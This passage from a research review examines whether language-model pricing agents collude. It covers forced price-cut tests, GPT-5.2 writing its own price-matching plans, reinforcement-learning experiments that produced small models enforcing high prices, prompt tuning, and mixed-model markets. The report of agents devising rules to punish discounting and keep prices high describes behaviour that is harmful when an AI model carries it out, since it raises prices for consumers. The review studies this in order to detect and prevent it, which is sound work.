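A full match by the rival is enough to make this cut unprofitable. With a thousand people on the beach, each kiosk earns $328 a day when both charge $1.81. The kiosk that cuts its price earns $367 that day, a gain of $39. If it then goes back to $1.81 while its rival charges $1.63, it earns only $229 that day, which is $99 less than it earned before the cut.

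### What an ordinary competitor would do

Even a seller who thinks only about today's profit does best to follow a rival's price cut part of the way, so a response above zero is not necessarily punishment. In the kiosk market, when a rival cuts its price from $1.81 to $1.63, the seller's most profitable price falls from about $1.62 to about $1.54. That drop of about 8 cents after an 18-cent cut is a response of 0.43.

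Tran and Yu calculate this baseline from the prices each pair had reached. It mostly lies between 0.29 and 0.44, and they count a response as punishment only if it is clearly higher. They also require the price cut to be unprofitable, but this condition is weak. At $1.81, a kiosk that makes a one-day cut just about breaks even against a rival with a response of 0.43, which is within the usual baseline range. Profit alone can hardly distinguish a punisher from an ordinary competitor, so the classification depends mainly on the size of the response.

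### Placebos, currency and known punishers

As a placebo test, Tran and Yu tell the same model that only the current period's profit counts. Punishing a rival lowers profit now to raise it later, so an agent with this goal has no reason to punish. If it still charges high prices or follows its rival closely, the cause must be something other than strategy.

They also multiply all prices and costs by ten. The competitive price becomes $14.73 and the monopoly price about $19.25, but the incentives stay the same, so a strategic agent should keep the same price index. An agent that always adds 50 cents to its cost would have an index of 0.06 in the original market and −0.94 in the rescaled one. A changing index therefore reveals a crude rule, but a constant index is much weaker evidence of strategy, because an agent that always charges twice its cost would also keep the same index.

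Finally, the test must be able to detect punishment when it exists. Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money. Tran and Yu also instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. It responded with a cut 1.72 times as large, and cheating cost the other seller about twice what a firm earns in a competitive period.

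However, it is debatable whether the Q-learning programs punish price cuts. In Tran and Yu's runs, too, they responded to a price rise by cutting, here by 1.26 times the rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each trained program with a scripted seller that started out cooperating and would punish any cut forever. Of 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut this seller within four periods and never cooperated again. Programs that had learned that price cuts bring punishment would presumably have kept cooperating.

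Much of this disagreement is about the word "enforcement". Tran and Yu apply it to any response that makes a price cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces the response, and by that standard the Q-learning programs enforce their high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ask whether a rival could profit from a longer, cleverer plan, and against most of these programs a rival could. A positive result in Tran and Yu's test shows only that a one-period price cut is unprofitable and gets a stronger response than competition would produce.

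### Eight models that did not punish

Only one of the nine pricing agents, GPT-5.2, met Tran and Yu's standard. The table gives their results, with profit as a multiple of what a firm earns under competition. The first six used Tran and Yu's prompt and faced the most profitable one-period price cut. The last three used the prompt from Fish and colleagues (version P1) and faced a 10 percent price cut.

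| Model | Price index | Index with prices ×10 | Profit | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 1.18 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.78 | about 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | not run | 1.09 | 0.42 |
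| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | not run | 1.14 | 1.01 |

The two smallest Qwen models charged well above the monopoly price and earned less than they would have under competition, which no cartel would choose. Phi-4's results resembled those of a fairly successful cartel when a bottle cost $1 to supply and those of a competitive market when it cost $10. Tran and Yu also ran Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The tenfold currency change moved the index in six of these seven set-ups, all of which used Tran and Yu's own prompt.

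Qwen3-32B's high prices seem better explained by copying a number from the prompt than by collusion. Its prices were almost exactly at the monopoly level, its profits were 39 percent above the competitive level, and its response of 0.51 was higher than an ordinary competitor's. These results are consistent with collusion, but the version told to ignore the future responded almost as strongly (0.48), so concern about future profits cannot explain the response. A rival that cut its price by 10 percent also came out ahead, by almost half of a competitive period's profit. In a separate check with the other prompt, where the rival's price was fixed at the monopoly level, Qwen3-32B often copied that price and earned only 68 percent of the profit available.

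Tran and Yu also found no punishment in a second market, where language models traded an asset whose true value they knew. A cartel in this market would hold back its orders so as not to move the price. Of 140 forced-deviation tests on traders without instructions to punish, 2 showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. Models without step-by-step reasoning hardly adjusted their orders to the amount of other trading, so on a collusion scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, two copies of Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a busy one.

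This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in most of these tests the traders could see only the total of all orders. When Tran and Yu told traders to punish on the basis of that total, random fluctuations kept triggering punishment, and the test could not detect the traders' response to real cheating. The 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders are more informative, and none of them showed significant punishment.

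### Why past prices and written plans mislead

Fish and colleagues inferred rewards and punishments partly from a regression of GPT-4's price on its rival's previous price. The same regression gives a larger coefficient for a version of gpt-oss-20b that was told to care only about the current period, and that version charged the lowest prices of any Tran and Yu tried. With more reasoning effort and the normal goal, gpt-oss-20b had a coefficient of 0.11, practically the same as GPT-4's, but its response when Tran and Yu forced a price cut was just 0.05.

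The regression can also miss a real cartel. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B agents to punish, but the agents never had to do so during ordinary play. Both charged the monopoly price in every period, so the regression had no price variation from which to estimate a coefficient and could not detect the threat of punishment.

Whether GPT-4 punished price cuts in the original experiment remains open, because Tran and Yu did not test it.

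What the agents write is also an unreliable guide to whether they will punish a price cut. Qwen3-8B with reasoning mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15 percent of its responses but responded to price cuts no more strongly than an ordinary competitor would. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate. The implanted plans described earlier show that an agent's notes can affect its next price, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the agent will carry out a threat.

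### GPT-5.2's matching rule

GPT-5.2's response to a 10 percent cut was 1.01, compared with a baseline of 0.37. The response was at least 0.77 even on the most cautious calculation, which treats each of the eight sessions as one observation. The rival also kept part of its price cut for several more periods.

The agents had written this rule down. One agent's plan included the instruction "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". In a session where the price settled at $1.81, one plan's stated aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Nine of the 16 final plans contained some rule for matching a lower price. Tran and Yu compare this to a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, which sounds good for customers but removes the competitor's reason to discount.

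To check that GPT-5.2's response to price cuts depended on future profit, the researchers rebuilt the $1.81 session with the same price record and notes, changing only the sentence about the agent's goal so that future profit no longer counted. The response dropped from about 1 to 0.40, close to the 0.43 expected from an ordinary competitor. The agent's input still included a plan to match price cuts, but the agent no longer followed it. This is the best evidence so far that a prompted language model punishes price cuts for the sake of later profit. It comes from four forced cuts in a single session, which the researchers picked afterwards because its prices looked like a cartel's.

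Only two of the eight sessions ended at cartel-like prices, so being able to punish price cuts did not reliably produce them. In another session, both agents settled near the competitive price despite having plans for responding to cuts. In yet another, they defended a price of $2.56, far above the monopoly level, and earned 39 percent less than under competition. A matching rule helps sellers hold whatever price they have reached, but it does not help them find a profitable one.

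The test shows how an agent would respond if its rival cut prices, but not whether the rival refrains from cutting because it expects that response. GPT-5.2's frequent remarks about price wars make this explanation plausible but don't establish it.

### Two sets of GPT-5.2 runs

Fish and colleagues and Tran and Yu both ran GPT-5.2 with prompt P1 and high reasoning effort, but their averages differ.

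| | Original study | Forced-deviation study |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 21 | 8 |
| Periods in each run | 300 | 100 |
| Periods used for the averages | 251–300 | 51–100 |
| Average price index | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Average profit (competition = 1) | 1.22 | 1.14 |

The most important difference is probably the length of the runs. GPT-5.2 tends to start with very high prices and lower them slowly, and in two of the eight shorter sessions prices were still falling at the end. With more time, prices in those sessions might have fallen to more profitable levels, which would bring both averages closer to the original ones.

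Other details of the set-up differ. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 at a single currency scale, while the original design used three. They drew a new price ceiling for each session, while the original design used a fixed multiple of the monopoly price. A stated ceiling could influence the opening price. They also kept the original plans and insights files, whereas Fish and colleagues say their checks on newer models used a newer memory design. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so their effects are unknown.

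The two results may not conflict. Tran and Yu ran only eight sessions, which were very different from one another, so their 95 percent confidence interval for average profit is wide, from 0.87 to 1.41 times the competitive level. That range includes the original 1.22, so their result is too imprecise to show that GPT-5.2 earns no more than a competitive firm. The studies also test for different things, since Fish and colleagues use the looser definition of collusion, which considers only outcomes.

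### Does the cause of a high price matter?

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* defends measuring outcomes. It argues that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them, and that language models are too opaque for anyone to identify that reasoning. Competition authorities cannot observe executives' reasoning either, and they act on conduct. The paper therefore measures whether prices stabilize and how far they are above the competitive level, which it considers the only practical test at present.

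The first half of this argument is right about the immediate harm. The second half is a less convincing objection to Tran and Yu, because a seller's response to a discount is itself conduct, and they measured it without looking inside the model. When researchers can copy the agents, the test takes about as many model calls as the original run.

The cause of the high prices also affects how long the harm is likely to last. Against Qwen3-32B, a competitor could have profited by cutting its price, so a better pricing program or a more attentive manager might have brought prices down. A competitor that tried this against GPT-5.2's matching rule at $1.81 would have lost money. The remedies differ too, since changing the model or prompt may remove a crude pricing habit. The difference is smaller than it would be for human cartels, because changing one sentence of GPT-5.2's goal also stopped it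 from punishing.

Comparing patient with impatient agents partly gets around the problem. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two agents with long horizons charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two agents that gave no weight to future profits charged about the competitive price. This difference makes it less likely that the high prices came from a simple tendency to overcharge, but it does not show that either agent would have punished a price cut.

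Tests that force a price cut can miss some kinds of punishment. A seller might ignore a one-day cut but retaliate against one that lasted a week, or respond only to cuts much deeper than 10 percent. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their test could overlook such strategies. They also did not test leading models from companies other than OpenAI, or agents that could use other software tools.

Whether punishment enforces high prices can also depend on market conditions. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) applied a similar test to simulated bidders in a power market. In one low-demand scenario, after one bidder deviated, the others bid more aggressively, which reduced its gain, and then returned to their earlier bids. In a medium-demand scenario, they did not respond this way, and the deviating bidder kept its gain.

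A further obstacle for regulators is that they usually cannot copy a firm's pricing agent and its market. Tran and Yu suggest running the agent in a replica of its market, or comparing real markets in which a seller cut its price with similar markets without such a cut. Either approach would give less certain answers than comparing two copies of the same simulation.

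## How training can produce an agent that keeps prices high

None of the nine language models in Tran and Yu's test had any training in pricing, yet GPT-5.2 produced its own rule for matching price cuts. A developer who trains an agent specifically for pricing can do more to influence its prices, by choosing the text it learns from, rewarding it for profit, picking the rivals it practises against, and refining its prompt. Researchers have run experiments on rewards, rivals and prompts, but the influence of the training text is still conjecture.

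### What the model has read

A language model's training text presumably includes economics textbooks, business advice and news about cartels. A model that has read many warnings about price wars might avoid them when it sets prices. Fish and colleagues found that their GPT-4 agents charged more when the agents' notes warned against a price war, but they leave open what in the model's training made it avoid price wars. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour precisely to particular training documents.

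Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) found that managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and overestimated what it would earn. A model that imitates competent business writing might pick up a preference for high prices, though this is only a guess. Training text can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 charged different prices under prompts P1 and P2. Researchers could test the effect of the text directly by training two copies of a model, one without the passages on price wars and cartels, and comparing the prices they set.

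### Rewarding a small model for profit

In reinforcement learning, the developer lets a model act, scores the results, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Tran and Yu did this in the kiosk market, mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Before training, the model typically charged $8.60 for a product that cost $1, and it earned 13 percent of the competitive profit.

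Tran and Yu's main method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same 16-period market eight times. Each price gets credit for the profit in its own period and in later ones, with each later period counting 10 percent less than the one before. Prices that get more credit than the average across the eight runs become more likely. If all eight runs contain the same prices, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to compare. As a placebo, they also trained versions that got credit only for the current period's profit.

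The researchers first trained the model through self-play. Within 50 rounds of training, prices fell to about the competitive level, and the trained model then charged its cost plus 50 cents in all but 2 of 8,000 decisions. When the researchers forced one copy to cut its price by 10 percent, the other did not react. The model kept its 50-cent markup even after they multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which raised the competitive markup to $4.73. The version with no stake in future profits learned almost the same rule. A copy of the model never undercuts in any systematic way, so self-play did not train the model to respond to its rival's prices.

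A fixed habit can still produce cartel-like profits in some markets. In Tran and Yu's asset-trading market, Qwen3-0.6B learned through self-play to place an order equal to the asset's value every time. When there was a lot of other trading, this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. With half as much other trading, a model that had learned the same habit earned only 0.30 times the competitive profit.

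### A rival that copies and a rival that cheats

Tran and Yu next trained the model against a scripted rival that always charged whatever the model had charged in the previous period (tit-for-tat). Undercutting this rival wins customers for one period and then brings the rival's price down too. The model learned to charge about the monopoly price, while the version that ignored the future undercut its rival until prices were competitive.

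The researchers then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. Both copies charged $2.00, twice their cost and slightly above the monopoly price, and each earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. But neither reacted when the other cut its price, so either could profit by undercutting. All three training runs ended this way. The model had learned not to cut its own price, but because tit-for-tat never cuts first, it hadn't learned how to respond when a competitor does.

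A developer who doesn't want high prices could still create an agent that keeps them high. If the training simulation is based on a real market in which competitors match each other's prices, the simulated rival would match prices too.

The other scripted rival, a cheater, normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it had a 50 percent chance in each period of cutting that price by 10 to 25 percent. Only a price war stopped the cuts, and it stopped them for ten periods. To start one, the model had to respond in the period after a cut with a price at least 10 cents below both the competitive price and the cheater's price.

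The model learned to copy the cheater's last price instead of learning to fight this price war. Copying was profitable because the cheater's next price did not depend on whether the model had copied the cut, and about half the time it was back at the monopoly price. When that happened, a model that had copied the cut was the cheaper seller. The model couldn't get the same benefit by cutting first, because the cheater responded to an unprovoked cut by charging the competitive price for a period.

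So the model had learned to exploit a cheater, but the same rule had a different effect when two copies competed. In seven of nine training runs, the copies charged $2.00 and each matched the other's cuts in full. In four of these, a forced 10 percent cut lost money, so the copies were enforcing their high price. In the other three, the cut was profitable. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove prices down to cost or below.

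The copies trained against tit-for-tat also charged $2.00 and earned almost the same profit, so prices and profits alone would not be enough to tell which pairs enforced the high price. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, a price cut lost money against the agent that had trained with the cheater but was profitable against the agent that had trained against tit-for-tat.

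### What a price cut earns at $2.00

Suppose both kiosks charge $2.00 and there are a thousand people on the beach. Under the demand formula, each kiosk sells to a third of them and earns $333 a day. If one kiosk cuts its price to $1.80, it sells to 527 people and earns $421. The $88 gain is 0.39 of the $223 that a kiosk earns under competition, which matches what Tran and Yu measured for the pairs that did not respond. If the other kiosk stays at $2.00, the cheating kiosk keeps the whole gain.

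Now suppose both kiosks copy each other's last price. The day after the cut, the second kiosk charges $1.80, while the first goes back to $2.00, the second kiosk's price the day before. The first kiosk now earns $237, $97 less than before the cut. The kiosks keep swapping prices each day, so the first kiosk alternates between earning $88 more and $97 less than it did before the cut.

Because the gain comes first, this cut loses money only if the kiosk values tomorrow's dollar at more than 88/97, or about 91 cents. Under the permanent punishment worked out earlier for the monopoly price, the threshold was 39 cents, so copying is a weak deterrent. If tomorrow's dollar is worth 95 cents, the endless back-and-forth costs the cheating kiosk a total of 0.18 of a day's competitive profit. But over nine days the kiosk gains 0.20, because the ninth day is a day on which it gains.

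Tran and Yu measured gains over nine periods, and their count of four enforcing runs depends partly on that choice. If they had measured for longer, some of the runs in which the price cut was profitable might also have counted as enforcing.

The copies do not always alternate. In the first training run, both sellers mostly stayed at the lower price, and the seller that made the cut lost 0.18 of the competitive profit over the nine periods. Two kiosks that stay at $1.80 earn $327 each, only $6 or $7 less than at $2.00, because $2.00 was already too high. Most of the cheating kiosk's loss therefore comes from the day when it charges more than the other kiosk.

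The size of the price cut also matters. The next table shows the results of the same formula for four cuts from $2.00, again as fractions of the competitive profit.

| Price after the cut | Gain that day | Loss the next day if the rival copies it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.96 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| $1.90 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| $1.80 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| $1.60 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

A cut to $1.60 gains barely more than a cut to $1.80, but costs twice as much if the rival copies it. Small cuts are profitable even when the rival copies them, because they move the price closer to the monopoly level. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in the first run, where cuts of 2 and 5 percent were profitable and a 20 percent cut lost heavily. Two copies at $2.00 are therefore not in a stable cartel, since either could profit by cutting its price a few cents.

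### Why the model never learned the price war

A price war against the cheater cost 27 percent of one period's competitive profit, but over 16 periods, a seller that answered each cheat with a war would have earned 5 percent more than one that matched the cuts. The delay before this gain was not the obstacle to learning either, because the training method credits each price with later profits. According to Tran and Yu, a war early in a session would have received more credit than matching, by about one period's competitive profit.

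The model hardly ever responded to a cheat with a price war, doing so only 5 to 23 times in the about 40,000 responses in each training run. To match the rival, it only needed the rival's last price, which was in the prompt, but to start a war it had to come up with a price itself. The eight parallel runs also agreed more often as training went on, and when they agreed, the model had nothing to learn from.

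Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt to test how strongly the models depend on numbers in it. That price is low enough to count as a price war. Sixteen of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B then opened at exactly $1.34 in nearly every session, and 12 kept charging it. Nothing had provoked these low opening prices, so they were not punishment. A list price or a suggested price in a firm's prompt might override an agent's training in the same way.

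Q-learning programs, which try every price, did find the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience as the language model. With an amount of experience closer to the language model's, they found it in only one of 50 runs.

During training, Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model began to wage price wars on its own, in 30 to 58 percent of its responses. It did not begin to do so when they left the inserted wars out of the update.

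Even then, the copies seldom applied what they had learned to new situations. In three of the four runs, two copies fought a price war only under conditions like those in training, after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. At $2.00, where they settled, they matched a 10 percent cut once, and the cut was profitable. In the remaining run, they also fought at $2.00, and a 10 percent cut cost the cheating copy more than two periods' competitive profit. Punishment could also be excessive. In one of two runs with fewer forced price wars, the copies undercut each other in all 40 test sessions until prices were at or below cost, and usually until they reached zero.

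### Other models and methods

The table summarises the runs in which credit included future profits. "High price" means the price index was at least 0.5 when the model played a copy of itself. "Enforced" means the copies also matched a 10 percent price cut and the cut lost money. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is another common training method, which can keep learning even when parallel runs agree.

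| Training rival | Model and method | Runs | High price | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheater | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Cheater | Qwen3-0.6B with PPO | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheater | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheater | Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variants of the cheater | Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 1 | 0 |
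| Cheater, with forced wars | Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The other two models learned to charge high prices when trained against tit-for-tat, but when two copies of either model competed with each other, they kept cutting their prices until they were below the competitive level. When the cheater cheated in 80 percent of periods instead of 50, the model charged about the competitive price rather than a high one.

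These numbers are too small to estimate precisely how often such training would produce enforcement. For the nine main runs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 14 to 79 percent. The models have at most 4 billion parameters and gave short answers without step-by-step reasoning. Their rivals in training were either copies of themselves or simple scripts. Some of what the models learned was tied to particular numbers. When prices were multiplied by ten, two of the seven high-priced pairs from the main runs dropped their prices to well below the competitive level.

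Size alone does not seem to help a model find the price war. In Tran and Yu's checks on untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only 2 of 31,543 responses to the cheater were price wars. A model that reasons before answering could behave differently. GPT-5.2 already writes plans for responding to price cuts, so training it for profit would have those plans to reinforce, but nobody has reported such an experiment.

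Newer work does not yet fill this gap. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in the same kind of market. They used separate agents that learned side by side instead of copies of one agent. When trained on profit alone, the model never showed both high profits and a punishment pattern. Its average profit index was 0.18 when agents kept the same partner and 0.11 when partners changed.

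Arslan and colleagues then attached a Q-learning table that decided the price, and profits rose. Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by 0.27 on average over training. It did so even when agents couldn't see each other's prices or exchange messages, and so couldn't punish each other. This matters for anyone choosing training partners, but it is evidence about Q-learning more than about language models.

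Both sets of experiments suggest that small language models trained to maximize profit against rivals that are also learning end up setting prices near the competitive level. This result may depend on the training method and the amount of training.

### Prompts tuned for profit

A developer can also improve an agent without changing the model, by having software rewrite its prompt. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with two agents that sold competing products and shared one set of strategic instructions, which started blank. After the agents played several markets, another language model read the complete records and revised the instructions for the next round. Tian asked this model for general advice instead of specific prices and forbade it to use the instructions to pass secrets between the agents.

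Total profit did not change significantly over three rounds of tuning, but each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.0303 for the third round compared with the start). The tuning therefore seems to have made profits steadier and more evenly divided without making the overcharge much larger. Prices were already above the competitive level before any tuning.

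The revised instructions told agents to keep a stable discount relative to each other and to avoid identical prices. Tian also found steadier prices in markets not used in the tuning. These findings don't establish that agents would punish a price cut.

The result also may not apply to ordinary competitors. Both agents followed the same instructions, and the model that revised those instructions saw both firms' records, much as a shared pricing supplier would. Two firms that revised their instructions separately might each end up telling their agent to undercut the other.

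### High prices with and without intent

Developers who want high prices can prompt a model to keep them high. In the experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), an instruction to maximise profit was enough to bring prices and profits above the competitive level over 300 periods. An explicit instruction to collude raised the profitability of collusion by a further 38 percent. A prompt that only hinted at collusive practices, if anything, lowered it.

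Deliberate training was less dependable than this in Tran and Yu's experiments. Forcing price wars into training, which a developer would do only to teach punishment, produced enforcement in one of four runs. Training against the cheater without forced wars produced it in four of nine, although a developer might choose that rival just to prepare an agent for discounters. The samples are too small to rank the two methods, but forced price wars produced a far stronger punishment in the one run where they worked.

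To avoid high prices, a developer can train or instruct an agent to pursue other goals. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) proposes fine-tuning, or further training, on explicit economic preferences to reduce collusion between pricing agents. Instructions alone may not fully work. In experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, an agent told to minimise prices still kept a healthy profit margin, and one told to minimise profit still seemed to avoid losses. The prompts were more effective at steering GPT-5.4 away from collusion.

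## Whether different models or differently configured agents can coordinate

In most experiments so far, every seller ran the same language model. Competing shops are unlikely to be so alike, because they buy software from different suppliers, write their own instructions and see different data. Two kiosks that ask the same model for a price might both arrive at $1.92 just because the same reasoning ran twice, and that match would end once one of them switched to another company's model. But mixing models could also raise prices, if one tends to start high and the other tends to follow. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests both possibilities with four companies' models.

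A smaller difference between agents is the wording of their prompts. Prices stayed above the competitive level when a GPT-4 agent with prompt P1 faced one with prompt P2, and Fish and colleagues conclude that their results also hold when firms use different pricing agents. The test was narrow because both sellers ran on GPT-4 and both prompts opened with the same instruction to put long-run profit first. A shop that wrote its own prompt might not mention the long run.

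### Unequal patience and unequal data

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examines which differences should matter in theory. In the kiosk market, neither firm has reason to cheat only if both value tomorrow's dollar at about 39 cents or more today. An owner who is about to sell up and cares only about today's takings will undercut the monopoly price whatever her rival threatens. A rival who foresees this has no reason to keep the price up.

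The paper then adds the chance that nobody notices the cheating. Let D be the profit from cheating for one period, C the profit from colluding, N the profit under competition, and ρ the probability that the rival notices. Cheating doesn't pay if

δ ≥ (D − C)/[(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

With the kiosk profits from the opening section (0.412, 0.337 and 0.223), the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices cheating, 0.56 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. If the rival never notices, the firm would always cheat.

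To test these predictions, the researchers put agents built on an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, into the kiosk market. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. They ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping a run once the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

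| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Periods until the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Patient and short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees rival's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| Patient agent and adapting Q-learning program | $1.58 | 8% | never |
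| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The paper's stopping rule, which it calls a test for sustained collusion, only checks that the prices are close together. Two short-sighted agents passed it while charging the competitive price.

The theory predicts the direction of the patience result but not its size. If one seller gives no weight to the future, no price above $1.47 should last, yet these pairs averaged $1.62. In the run the paper describes in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one $1.60. The short-sighted agent would have earned the most by charging about $1.55, but by the demand formula, charging $1.60 cost it only 1 percent of its profit. Prices a little above the competitive level may persist because an agent gains so little by finding a more profitable price.

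The result for unequal data is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the detailed run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled on $1.60 early and stayed there. The other agent tried $1.65, got no response, and ended up at $1.55. The researchers conclude that a seller who cannot see price cuts cannot punish them. However, demand in this market has no random element, so a price cut always lowers the other kiosk's sales by a predictable amount. With a thousand people on the beach, a kiosk charging $1.60 sells 454 bottles if its rival charges the same and 413 if its rival charges $1.55.

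The agent therefore had evidence of the price cut but seems not to have used it. By the formula above, a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 should resist cheating even if its rival notices only one cheat in 25. The lower prices probably reflect how this model handles its own sales data more than the general effect of hiding prices.

In five runs per pairing with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the same-patience pair again charged the most, but at much higher prices. Two patient agents averaged $2.31, a patient and a short-sighted agent $2.00, and a pair with unequal data $2.09. The researchers interpret this as further evidence that differences between agents weaken collusion. Prices did fall, but $2.31 is far above the monopoly price. Two kiosks charging $2.31 would earn 0.239 each, hardly more than under competition, while at $2.00 they would earn 0.333 each, almost as much as in a perfect cartel.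 The mismatch in patience therefore lowered the price swimmers paid for water and probably increased the sellers' profits.

Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged an average of $1.05, barely above cost. In theory, a seller interested only in today's profit should charge $1.47, so the model departed from the theory in this pairing too.

### Language models against other pricing programs

The researchers also trained Q-learning programs in pairs until they settled, then matched each one against a language model. Prices never stayed close together for long, whether the program was frozen or still learning. The 2 and 8 percent figures in the table make these markets look somewhat more competitive than they were, because they are based on the lower of the two prices in the last period, while most of the other figures are averages.

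According to the paper, Q-learning programs cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. The failure to coordinate may have a simpler cause, since Calvano and colleagues' programs coordinated badly even with other Q-learning programs they had not trained with.

A language model can coordinate with a different kind of program. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a rule that raised its price by one step after a period with sales and lowered it by one step after a period without. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every customer, and sellers who charged the same price split the market. From the third period on, the language model matched the rule's price, so both sold something in every period and the rule kept raising its price. They reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows that using a different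 kind of program does not by itself protect buyers.

The outcome changed when the language model competed against coin betting, a learning method that uses its rival's visible prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. Coin betting kept its price one or two steps below the language model's and took 71 percent of the two firms' profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell.

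Firms could have good reason to adopt language models even where prices stay low. Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents that issue a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, running them ten times against each of four standard learning programs. The agents earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning.

### Model size and the number of sellers

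*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that a difference in model size hardly lowered prices. The larger model held its price at around $1.82 while the smaller one experimented and gradually began to follow. Once the smaller model had committed to a price between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one moved to $1.75. At $1.75 against $1.80, the larger model's kiosk would earn $343 a day and the smaller one's $300. However, both models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the result provides little evidence about whether models from different companies can coordinate.

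The same paper varied the number of patient agents from two to five, all running the 32-billion-parameter model. It reports prices above the competitive level by 22 percent with two agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But it uses the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, as the baseline for every market, although the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The table shows the results recalculated with the competitive and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

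| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported increase | Recalculated increase | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers settled on exactly the monopoly price, $2.00. This may be partly luck, because $2.00 is also a round number and twice the cost, and the small models that Tran and Yu trained settled on it with only two sellers. Four sellers took 542 periods to converge on a price, and five never did. The table's price for five sellers is the lowest in the final period.

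In the recalculated results, collusion still weakens as the number of sellers rises above three, which economists would expect, but the decline is much less steep than in the published results. Five sellers still charged clearly more than the competitive price.

### Four companies' models in one market

None of these markets contained models from different companies. Lee therefore used the four-seller version of the kiosk market to compare Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. These were each company's cheapest models, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. Each agent received a shortened version of prompt P1, its own notes and a record of the last 20 periods.

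Lee tested eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | $2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | $1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
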